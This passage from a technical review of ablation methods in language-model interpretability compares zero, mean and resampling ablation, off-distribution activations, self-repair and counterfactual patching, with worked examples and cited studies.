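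The main experiments used zero ablation. The researchers then repeated the tests, replacing activations with their averages at each token position over altered versions of the target task's inputs. In the table, necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when a task's circuit is ablated than when random parts of the same number and type are ablated, as a share of the intact model's accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy, in percentage points, the model loses on a task when that task's own circuit is ablated than when another task's is. EAP-IG and RelP are methods of estimating which parts matter.

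| Parts and search method | Necessity: zero | Necessity: mean | Specificity gap: zero | Specificity gap: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The contrast between the two kinds of circuit is equally clear under zero and mean ablation. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Individual results changed more than the averages did. For example, in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap for neurons found with EAP-IG rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points.

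This is good evidence that the main conclusions don't depend on zero ablation. But it covers only the final test, because the researchers didn't search for new circuits with a different baseline. They also took their averages over the task's own prompts, which preserves everything those prompts have in common. Averages over ordinary text would have been a harder test.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, ran a similar test on a different kind of intervention. They set some or all of the weights in one matrix to zero, generated text with the damaged model, and used another language model to check the text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow brain damage. Across five models with about a billion parameters each, damaging attention produced a different mix of symptoms from damaging MLP blocks. For example, MLP damage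 led more often to unclear, formulaic or off-topic text.

Roll and colleagues report highly similar findings when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. They still treat the experiment as a stress test of a damaged model rather than a measurement of what each part normally does. That caution is sensible because replacing weights with their average, unlike replacing activations with theirs, removes the component's learned structure and also changes the constant part of its output. Trained weights also tend to average close to zero, so using the average may have been nearly the same as using zero.

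### When the baseline changes the conclusion

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, changing the baseline weakened the result considerably. The researchers selected the 1% of units (single entries in the residual stream) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated these units in seven models and measured how often each model still gave the grammatical sentence of a pair the higher probability, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the same number of random units.

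| Ablation | Drop for selected units (points) | Drop for random units (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Under mean ablation, the drop for the selected units barely changed, but the drop for random units more than tripled, leaving about a third of the original difference. A researcher who looked only at the selected units would therefore have called the finding robust. The selected units still seem to matter more than others, but the evidence that they are special is much weaker than the zero-ablation figures suggest.

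Surprisingly, replacing random units with an average did more harm than zeroing them, possibly because of how the researchers computed the average. They took the mean "over the activations of all units in all layers", which could mean a separate average for each unit or a single average for all of them. A single average would be an unusual value for many units.

The same ambiguity affects the correlations between the drops under zero and mean ablation, which were very high in five models but lower in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2. In those five models, the mean was about 0.0001 or less. If the researchers used that one number for every unit, they essentially ran zero ablation twice, and we learn little from the near-perfect agreement about what would happen with each unit's own average. If they did use each unit's own average, the agreement is much stronger evidence that zero is a reasonable baseline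 in these models.

A small informal study from 2026, run by one person on a home computer, found an effect that changed sign. The experimenter used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into thousands of features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active mainly when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. To find out which of the layer's attention heads drove this feature, the experimenter ablated them one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences that each contained a repeated token.

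Zero ablation of one head cut the feature's activity by 57%, compared with 12% for the head that mattered most for the task. Mean ablation of the same head raised the feature's activity by 7%, and mean-ablating other heads did not reduce it substantially either. Only the zero ablation results suggested a simple circuit of one head and one feature. Ablating another head reduced the activity of a different feature, which responded to parallel phrasing, by about 30% under both methods.

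The experimenter concluded that the simple circuit was an artifact of zero ablation, but the mean ablation result could also be misleading, because the averages came from the same sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals that a repetition is present, the average would preserve some of that signal, and the feature could stay active under mean ablation even though the head normally drives it. Averages over sequences without repetition would help decide between these explanations. The result comes from one layer of one model and lacks a resampling test, so it is best treated as an example of how far two baselines can disagree, not as an estimate of how often they do.

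### Where the choice matters most

The risk is greatest when a component's average is large compared with its variation. Researchers can check this before running any ablation by computing each component's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the intended reference set. Zero and mean ablation will insert similar values if $\lvert\mu\rvert$ is much smaller than $\sigma$. If $\lvert\mu\rvert$ is much larger, a drop in performance under zero ablation may come almost entirely from removing the component's constant average.

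That check has to be done on individual activations, because massive activations are so rare that the average over all units and positions can be close to zero even when one unit has an enormous fixed value.

The choice of ablation also matters more when an experimenter ablates many components at once, because zero ablation removes each component's average output, and these averages can add up. Suppose $k$ components have average outputs of length $m$ that point in about the same direction, and independent deviations of typical size $s$. Zero ablation then removes a constant of length about $km$ from the residual stream, while the lost deviations have a combined size of about $s\sqrt{k}$. With $m = 1$ and $s = 3$, the constant is 1 and the deviation 3 for one component, but for 100 components the constant is 100 and the deviation 30. Real averages point in different directions and partly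 cancel, so the constant usually grows more slowly.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* shows the effect in GPT-2 small on predicting the third letter of an acronym. The method works from the last layer to the first and permanently removes each component whose ablation barely changes the predictions. Zero ablation deletes the component, while mean ablation replaces it with a fixed vector that the model adds to the residual stream on every input.

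With zero ablation, the researchers could shrink the model by at most about 20% before accuracy quickly fell to zero. With mean ablation, they could shrink it by 33% and keep 100% accuracy, leaving all the MLP blocks but only two of the original 144 attention heads. Most of the other heads must have contributed little to this task beyond a constant. A study that used only zero ablation would have classified many more heads as part of the mechanism.

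Ablating many units can also make selected and random units look alike. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, zeroing the 0.5% of units that responded most to grammar lowered performance by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for random units. At 5% of units, the drops were 15.17 and 12.72, so the general damage from removing random units was almost as large as the damage from removing the selected ones.

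Finally, mean ablation can mislead when the reference set differs from the test set. In the original worked example, suppose 90% of the reference inputs have the answer "6" but the test inputs are evenly split. The average is then 5.8 instead of 5, and the later layer gives "6" a probability of 83% on every test input. The loss is 0.98, which is closer to the 1.13 under resampling than to the 0.69 when the reference set matches the test set. The component is unchanged, so the extra loss comes entirely from the choice of reference set.

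The same can happen with difficulty. Suppose a component's output is larger on hard questions, and later layers give an obvious answer more or less weight depending on that output. Replacing the output with its average over an easy set would then make the model process hard questions as if they were easy, and part of the performance drop on hard questions would come from that error. Averages from a harder set would cause the opposite error on easy questions. An experimenter can check for this by computing the averages separately on easy and hard examples and testing whether the ranking of components stays the same.

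## What does a network do with activations it never meets in normal use?

A replacement value may not fit with the rest of the run, even with a well-chosen reference set. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined whether common interventions create off-distribution activations, which it calls divergent, and when the divergence matters.

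### Ordinary values in an unusual combination

Suppose a layer's activation has only two coordinates, and every input of a certain class gives a point inside a circle of radius $r$. One input gives the rightmost point, $(r, 0)$ measured from the centre, and another gives the topmost point, $(0, r)$. An experimenter who takes the first coordinate from the first input and the second coordinate from the other gets the point $(r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

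$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = \sqrt{2}\,r \approx 1.41\,r$$

In this worst case, each coordinate is a value that the class produces, but the patched point is well outside the circle. Two points near the centre would combine into a point inside the circle.

Grant and colleagues prove that the problem affects nearly every shape if the experimenter tries enough pairs. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes contains every point made by mixing the coordinates of its points. In such a box, each coordinate can take any value in its range, whatever the others are. Real activations are far less free to vary if Li and Janson are right that the other neurons in a layer almost determine each neuron's value.

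A second example shows how such a mixture can mislead. A network decides by the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On every natural input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and only $h_3$ and $h_4$ affect the decision. One input gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, so $y = 1$. Another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$, so $y = -1$. If an experimenter copies only $h_2$ from the second input into the first, the activation becomes $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and $y$ becomes −1, as it was on the second input. In normal use $h_2$ has no net influence, but this result makes it look as if $h_2$ determines the decision. The value 3 does occur naturally for $h_2$, but only when $h_1$ is also 3. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, though near-cancellation could arise when activations vary in only a few directions.

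### How far three methods move activations

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models under three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds to an activation the difference between its averages under two conditions, in order to turn one condition into the other. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a task that requires matching entities with their attributes, using 100 contexts and four token positions.
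- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with a version rebuilt from its features. They compared 2,000 rebuilt vectors with natural ones at layer 25 of the same model.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search, which learns a new set of axes for the activation space so that one group of coordinates stands for a variable in a hypothesised algorithm. The experimenter then swaps that group between two inputs. They used 1,000 vectors from a model with 7 billion parameters.

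Their main measure was the earth mover's distance. For two sets with the same number of points, this is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. In the earlier example of a component that outputs 4 or 6, mean ablation turns {4, 6} into {5, 5}. Each point moves by 1, so the distance is 1. Two samples of natural activations also differ a little, so Grant and colleagues used the distance between them as a baseline.

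The distance was above this baseline for all three methods. Even rebuilding an activation from its own features, with no intended change, moved it. But none of the three is a standard ablation, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about zero, mean or resampling ablation. The swap in Boundless DAS comes closest, since it resembles a counterfactual ablation of part of an activation.

The distance also predicts damage poorly. In the example with 4 and 6, it is zero for resampling, yet resampling does more damage than mean ablation. Grant and colleagues state that their measurements don't invalidate the three methods.

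### When an unfamiliar activation is harmless

Later layers may give the same result for the altered activation as for the original. If the next layer multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the alteration $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

For example, a layer that uses only the sum of two coordinates gives the same output if one rises by 3 and the other falls by 3. Grant and colleagues extend the idea of a null-space from one matrix to all the remaining layers together. An alteration is in the behavioural null-space if adding it leaves the network's final output unchanged on every input considered.

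The altered state can still be one that never occurs naturally. Suppose coordinate $b$ is large and positive whenever coordinate $a$ is large, and later layers use only the sign of $b$. Copying a small positive $b$ into a run with a large $a$ creates a new combination, but the output stays the same because $b$ is still positive.

### When it activates an unused pathway

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it activates parts of the network that are silent in normal use, or if it changes behaviour in situations that the experimenter doesn't test. They construct a small network to show both. It takes an activation with four entries and computes three hidden units:

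$$u_1 = \max(0,\ 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\ h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \max(0,\ h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three. A positive score means class A, and a score of zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds the class A average minus the class B average, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to the class B activations.

| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
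|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

After the patch, both class B activations count as class A and get the same two scores that class A activations normally get. But the first one gets its score entirely from $u_3$, which is zero for all four natural activations, so the network reaches the expected answer by a route it never uses on them.

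As a check, Grant and colleagues move each patched activation to the nearest point on the line between the two natural class A activations. The score drops to zero, and they conclude that divergence had caused the change of class. However, the nearest point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ in both cases. This is the average of the two class A activations, and the network assigns it to class B, so the check replaces one unnatural activation with another. The result also shows a danger of mean ablation, because the average of a set of activations can lack a property that all of them share.

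Zero ablation can activate the same unused unit. The third entry, $h_3$, is 1 for every natural activation, so mean-ablating it changes nothing. Setting it to zero activates $u_3$ for both class A inputs and raises their scores from 0.25 and 0.5 to 1.25 and 1.5. Every input still gets the right label, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the difference between the two ablations.

A change of this kind may affect the output only in another context. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value $c$ that comes from elsewhere. For the first patched activation, the outputs for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and $c - 0.5$. When A and B tie for the highest output, the network chooses A because ties go to the first class. Once $c$ exceeds 0.75, it chooses C instead. Natural class B activations give 0, 0.25 and $c - 1$, so the network would choose C for them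 only if $c$ exceeded 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts with a low $c$ would call the patch a success and miss the range in which it causes a new error. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. Ruling it out would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible.

### Why harm depends on the claim

Whether a patch is good evidence depends on the claim. In the small network, adding the mean difference does make the network output class A, and someone who only wants to control the output may not care which hidden unit causes this. But the network does not normally recognise class A this way. Similarly, a change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ does not affect a claim about the output of the whole matrix multiplication, but it can invalidate a claim about what an individual weight contributes to that output.

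For this reason, Grant and colleagues argue that researchers must decide which claims matter before they can list every harmless divergence. A researcher may even want to move an activation within the null-space, to check that later layers give the same output. The paper offers no general method for recognising harmful divergence, but it proposes an extra training objective, the counterfactual latent loss, which keeps altered activations closer to natural ones.

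Ablation studies often move between two claims. One is that the network can do the task without a component. This concerns the altered network, so a normally unused pathway that takes over counts as part of what the network can do. The other is that the component contributes little in normal use, and here the same pathway makes the evidence misleading because the claim is about the unaltered network. Self-repair is the best-studied case of this.

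### Measuring self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair by comparing two measures of a layer's importance in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model with 32 layers. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the token the model prefers, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the experimenter ablates the layer and lets the later layers recompute. On 1,209 factual prompts, with replacement activations from 15 other prompts, the direct effect was usually larger than the total effect. This is surprising because an ablation should also disrupt the later layers that use the output, which would make the total effect at least as large.

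McGrath and colleagues found that two changes in later layers explained the difference. A later attention layer contributed more to the preferred token's logit, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the researchers ablated the attention at layer 23, its direct effect on a prompt accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated.

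Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the logit of the correct next token and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 loses all of it but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

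Rushing and Nanda ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn by resampling its output, using a million tokens of the model's training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in other model families. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases, the correct token's logit ended up higher than before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda think partial repair is tolerable when a researcher only wants to know whether a component matters, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. It is a more serious problem for borderline cases and for estimates of effect size.

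### Repair that involves no other component

Part of the effect has a simple arithmetical cause. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head with no components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

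$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ is the factor before the ablation and $S'$ the factor after it. Suppose that the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the expected loss has disappeared, although no other component has changed its output.

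The size of this effect depends on the ablation baseline. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest, the factor shrank in 90.66% of cases under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had contributed positively to it. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They consider this estimate rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%.

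They also traced some repair to individual neurons that normally offset part of a head's effect. If the head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, the intact network gains only $0.3x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in its layer, restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Different neurons did this on different text.

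### Is self-repair normal or a product of the ablation?

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair serves a purpose, but the normalisation result made them more cautious. They point out that an ablated network may be in a state that no input could produce, and that many cases of apparent repair could be uninteresting side effects. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to repair themselves from dropout, but McGrath and colleagues ruled this out for Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that training itself occasionally breaks a component, which would favour networks that can work without it.

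Rushing and Nanda's preferred explanation of self-repair, which they call speculative, doesn't depend on components being broken. They suggest that each layer improves the current guess at the next token, and that several heads can do the same task. The earliest of these heads does it and leaves a signal that the task is done, so later heads do less. If an experimenter removes the first head, the task remains undone and a later head does it. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads that replace ablated name-copying heads also copy names on some ordinary text, with nothing ablated. They also start copying names in the test sentences if an experimenter gives them the residual stream that the primary heads normally receive. However, ablating some heads that do very basic copying doesn't seem to trigger any repair.

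One way to distinguish a normal mechanism from a side effect is to make the intervention small. A normal mechanism should respond in proportion to changes that occur in everyday use. A side effect might appear only when an activation leaves its natural range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this test on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The experimenters moved these neurons step by step from their value on a statement, $a$, towards their value $a'$ on a partner statement with the opposite answer. A replacement value $v$ has the dose

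$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

so the dose is +1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the partner's value. For each of 81 later directions (mostly single neurons), they measured the contribution to the verdict at each dose. In 68 of them it changed with the dose along roughly a straight line, and in 52 of these it rose as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½, with a median error of 9% of each direction's range.

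This is good evidence that the later neurons were already responding to the signal in the intact network, rather than switching on when it disappeared. The study covers one task, though, and the researchers selected directions whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity. They acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

The dose also helps explain why standard ablations give such different results. For the component that outputs 4 or 6, mean ablation has a dose of 0 on every input. Zero ablation has a dose of −5 when the component would have output 6, and +5 when it would have output 4. It therefore makes the signal five times as large, and also reverses it on half the inputs. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight-line relation no longer holds beyond a dose of −1, so the response to zero ablation may be a poor guide to responses in normal use.

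*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether the repair depends on what is removed or only on how much damage the removal does. The researchers first removed the three primary name-copying heads from GPT-2 small. The model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57, so their response did support the answer. The researchers then searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the primary heads in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they shifted the model's predictions.

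They ranked all the other heads by how much more each one mattered after a removal. A backup ranked above an ordinary head 94% of the time when the primary heads were removed, but only about 40% of the time, no better than chance, when the matched sets were removed. Holding normalisation fixed raised the 94% to 98%. General disruption therefore doesn't explain why these backups respond. The backups also contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were already active before the ablation.

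Normalisation is the part of self-repair that looks most like a product of the ablation. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures measure different things, but a gap is expected because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while exchanging one natural value for another need not. Most of the remaining compensation seems to come from connections that are active in normal use, but that doesn't make the amount normal, since no input removes three heads at once.

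Training may strengthen these connections. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) tracked the self-repair of one name-copying head while fine-tuning a model on the same task. The self-repair grew roughly linearly until it changed abruptly. This result is preliminary and covers a single head, but ordinary fine-tuning includes no ablations, so the model can't have learned self-repair by being trained on ablated activations.

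### How much damage self-repair can hide

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair into parts that add up exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution lost from the damaged heads, and $H$ is the fall in the model's preference for the right name. $R$ is the repair from heads that normally suppress the answer and now suppress it less, $B$ is the repair from all other components, and $N$ is the repair from normalisation. With ten heads zeroed in GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits: $R$ was 0.32, $B$ was 0.51 and $N$ was 0.14.

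They then compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They also damaged heads more mildly by rounding their weights to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the resources needed to run a model.

| Model and damage | Direct contribution lost | Fall in preference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, heads zeroed | 0.50 | −0.05 | 110% |
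| Pythia-12B, heads zeroed | 0.50 | 0.38 | 24% |
| Pythia-410M, ten heads rounded to 4 bits | 1.70 | 0.54 | 68% |

The last row shows that self-repair can occur without zero ablation, since the rounded heads were still running. But the rounding was deliberately crude, so their outputs may also have been off-distribution.

In the first two rows, ablation removed the same direct contribution from both models, but Pythia-410M became slightly better at the task, while Pythia-12B's preference fell by most of the amount removed. Much of the difference came from the suppressing heads, which took away about 25% of the intact preference in Pythia-410M and 5% in Pythia-12B, so the smaller model had much more suppression to release. A researcher who compared only the models' outputs would conclude that the ablated heads matter in Pythia-12B and not in Pythia-410M, although they contributed the same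 amount in both.

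## How can an ablation be run without leaving the model's usual distribution?

The simplest precaution is counterfactual ablation, which replaces an activation with one from an almost identical input. No precaution keeps an ablated run entirely within the model's usual distribution, so researchers also compare the ablation with others of the same size, measure how unusual the altered activations are, or use training to reduce the mismatch.

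### Counterfactual pairs

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares paired prompts with random noise as ways to corrupt a model's input. Both methods then restore one component's activation to its value on the original input and measure how much this recovers the correct answer. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the noise method adds large random values to the subject's token embeddings. The paired method replaces the subject with a similar one that has the same number of tokens, giving "The Colosseum is in".

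On 145 pairs of factual prompts, adding noise made the MLP blocks around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL look especially important. This peak was two to five times higher under noise than with paired prompts, where it almost disappeared. The two methods also identified different attention heads as important for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. One early head normally helps the model by detecting that a name has occurred twice, but under noise it appeared to do harm. The noise had largely disrupted its usual attention pattern, probably because the head reads the noisy vectors directly. When the researchers swapped names instead, the name-copying heads near the output kept their usual pattern, with the two names exchanged.

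This suggests that noise pushes the network off-distribution, although Zhang and Nanda call the evidence tentative and don't claim that the peak under noise is illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the paired prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions for patching between a pair of prompts. Putting an activation from the altered prompt into the original run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. Putting an activation from the original prompt into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The results can differ if two heads can each supply the answer alone, because replacing one in the original run changes nothing, but restoring one in the altered run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, replacing either one loses the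 answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

Paired prompts rule out unfamiliar text as the cause of a drop. But the inserted value may still conflict with the rest of the run, or support a particular wrong answer, as it did with the athletes and their sports. Pairs also test only what differs between the two prompts, so a component that does the same thing on both will look irrelevant. In open-ended text, it is often impossible to change one feature without changing others.

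### Random controls of the same size

A model may do worse after almost any disturbance, so researchers often repeat an ablation on randomly chosen components. If ablating the chosen components causes a much larger drop than ablating random ones of the same number, type and depth, general disruption can't be the whole explanation. This control can change a conclusion considerably. In one case, mean-ablating grammar units lowered performance by 7.88 points, but mean-ablating random units lowered it by 5.82.

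The equivalent control for a direction in activation space is a random vector of the same length. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes this test for a vector that shifts GPT-2 XL's text between anger and calm. Adding a random vector of equal length at each position did not visibly change the kind of text the model wrote. A random vector ten times as long did change it, but the text stayed about as coherent.

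Matching a random vector only by length is a weak control, however, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose an activation has 100 directions, with a variance of 100 in one and 1 in each of the rest. A vector in a uniformly random direction has, on average, 1% of its squared length in the high-variance direction, while the difference between two real activations has about half. If later layers respond mainly to that direction, the random vector will have little effect, and the effect of almost any realistic change of the same length will look unusually large by comparison.

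Replacing an activation in GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Earlier work had therefore called these reconstruction errors pathological. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this comparison had misled researchers. They repeated it using the direction of the difference between two random vectors, both drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The covariance records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The effects were generally much closer, and nearly the same at layer 6, though the match varied from layer to layer.

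The control must also avoid removing the original activation by accident. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved activations towards random points drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of 32,000 real activations. Moving from $x$ towards a point $t$ means adding a multiple of $t - x$, which subtracts part of $x$. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving in such directions changed the output more than moving along the difference between two unrelated activations. This kind of control therefore suits interventions that also subtract the original activation, but it makes other interventions look too weak.

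Even a well-matched random control shows only that the chosen component or direction differs from random ones. The replacement could be misleading for that component in particular, for instance because the component has a large constant output, and ablating random components would not reveal this.

### Measuring how unusual an activation is

An experimenter can also check each altered activation against a record of natural ones. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

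$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

where $a$ is the altered activation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of natural activations. In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In several dimensions, it also takes account of how the coordinates vary together.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9. For a point $(x, y)$, the formula becomes

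$$D = \sqrt{\frac{x^2 + y^2 - 1.8\,xy}{0.19}}$$

The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, and every coordinate is within its normal range. But the coordinates nearly always rise and fall together, so only the second point is unusual. A distance that accounts for this correlation is 1.5 for the first point and 6.7 for the second. Checking one coordinate at a time would not reveal that the second point is unusual.

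*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds the check into a software library for studying reward models, which score answers and help train language models. The library flags any altered activation with a distance above 2. It then classifies the divergence as harmless if the effect is less than 10% of the original score difference between two answers, and as pernicious otherwise. It also issues a warning if more than 30% of the components in a run are classified as pernicious.

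These cut-offs are rules of thumb. The average value of $D^2$ over the natural activations equals the number of dimensions, so a typical distance is about 1.4 in two dimensions but about 64 in 4,096, the width of one of the models Nadaf studied. A cut-off of 2, applied without rescaling to whole activations of that width, would flag nearly all of them, even those from ordinary text. It would be safer to set the cut-off from the data, for example at the distance that only 1% of held-out natural activations exceed. Estimating the covariance matrix also takes many examples. With fewer than 4,097 activations of this width, the matrix has no inverse and the formula fails unless the experimenter adjusts it.

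The distance also misses some off-distribution values. The mean has a distance of zero, so mean ablation always passes, even when no input produces the mean. For the component that outputs only 4 or 6, the impossible value 5 gets a distance of 0 and the two real values get 1. Nadaf's library fits a separate distribution for each component, so a resampled value will usually pass too, even if it conflicts with the rest of the run. Measuring the distance in the residual stream after the replacement would catch some of these conflicts.

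The 10% rule is also hard to interpret, since changing an important component should have a large effect. A small effect doesn't show that the change would be harmless in another context. Nadaf describes the check as a partial mitigation, which seems right. The check is most useful for finding results that need a second test with a different replacement.

### Training the intervention

The counterfactual latent loss uses the record of natural activations earlier, while the experimenter is still designing the intervention. Grant and colleagues applied it when training the axes in Boundless DAS. This training normally rewards axes along which swapping activations between two inputs produces the expected answer, however the network computes it.

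The extra objective gives each swap a natural target. Suppose the hypothesised algorithm has two variables, and the swap should leave them with the values $u$ and $w$. The experimenter collects activations from ordinary inputs on which the variables already have those values, and averages them to get a target, $h_{CL}$. For an altered activation $\hat h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{CL}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

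The first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises $\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL}$ plus the usual loss for wrong answers, where the experimenter chooses the coefficient $\epsilon$. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the experiment still studies the original model.

In a model with 7 billion parameters, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. Grant and colleagues also tested a version that applies only to the coordinates representing the variables, on a small artificial task with ten classes. This version reduced the earth mover's distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the share of swaps that gave the expected answer rose slightly, from 99.7% to 99.9%. Axes learned on one group of classes also worked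 better on the others. These results are some evidence that staying close to natural activations makes an intervention more reliable, but the second version has been tested only on simple synthetic tasks.

Using the loss requires a hypothesis about the network's variables and labelled inputs for each combination of their values. It works better for swapping a variable's value than for removing it, because there may be no natural activation that means "unknown". The loss also uses an average as its target, and an average can be unnatural, like that of the two class A activations in the small network described earlier. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the distance may not prevent unused pathways from becoming active. They therefore recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations, checking which hidden units it switches on, and repeating it in other contexts.

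### Retraining with parts removed

An experimenter can train a new network on the replacement instead of looking for one that is already in the original network's usual distribution. Hooker and colleagues turned this idea into a test called remove-and-retrain. An explanation method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The experimenter replaces the top 10% with the average colour, trains five new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy on altered test images. The experimenter then repeats the procedure at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than a random one does.

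The removal is within the new networks' usual distribution because every image they train on contains the constant colour, and they learn what information it carries. Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement is uninformative only if a model has learned to treat it that way.

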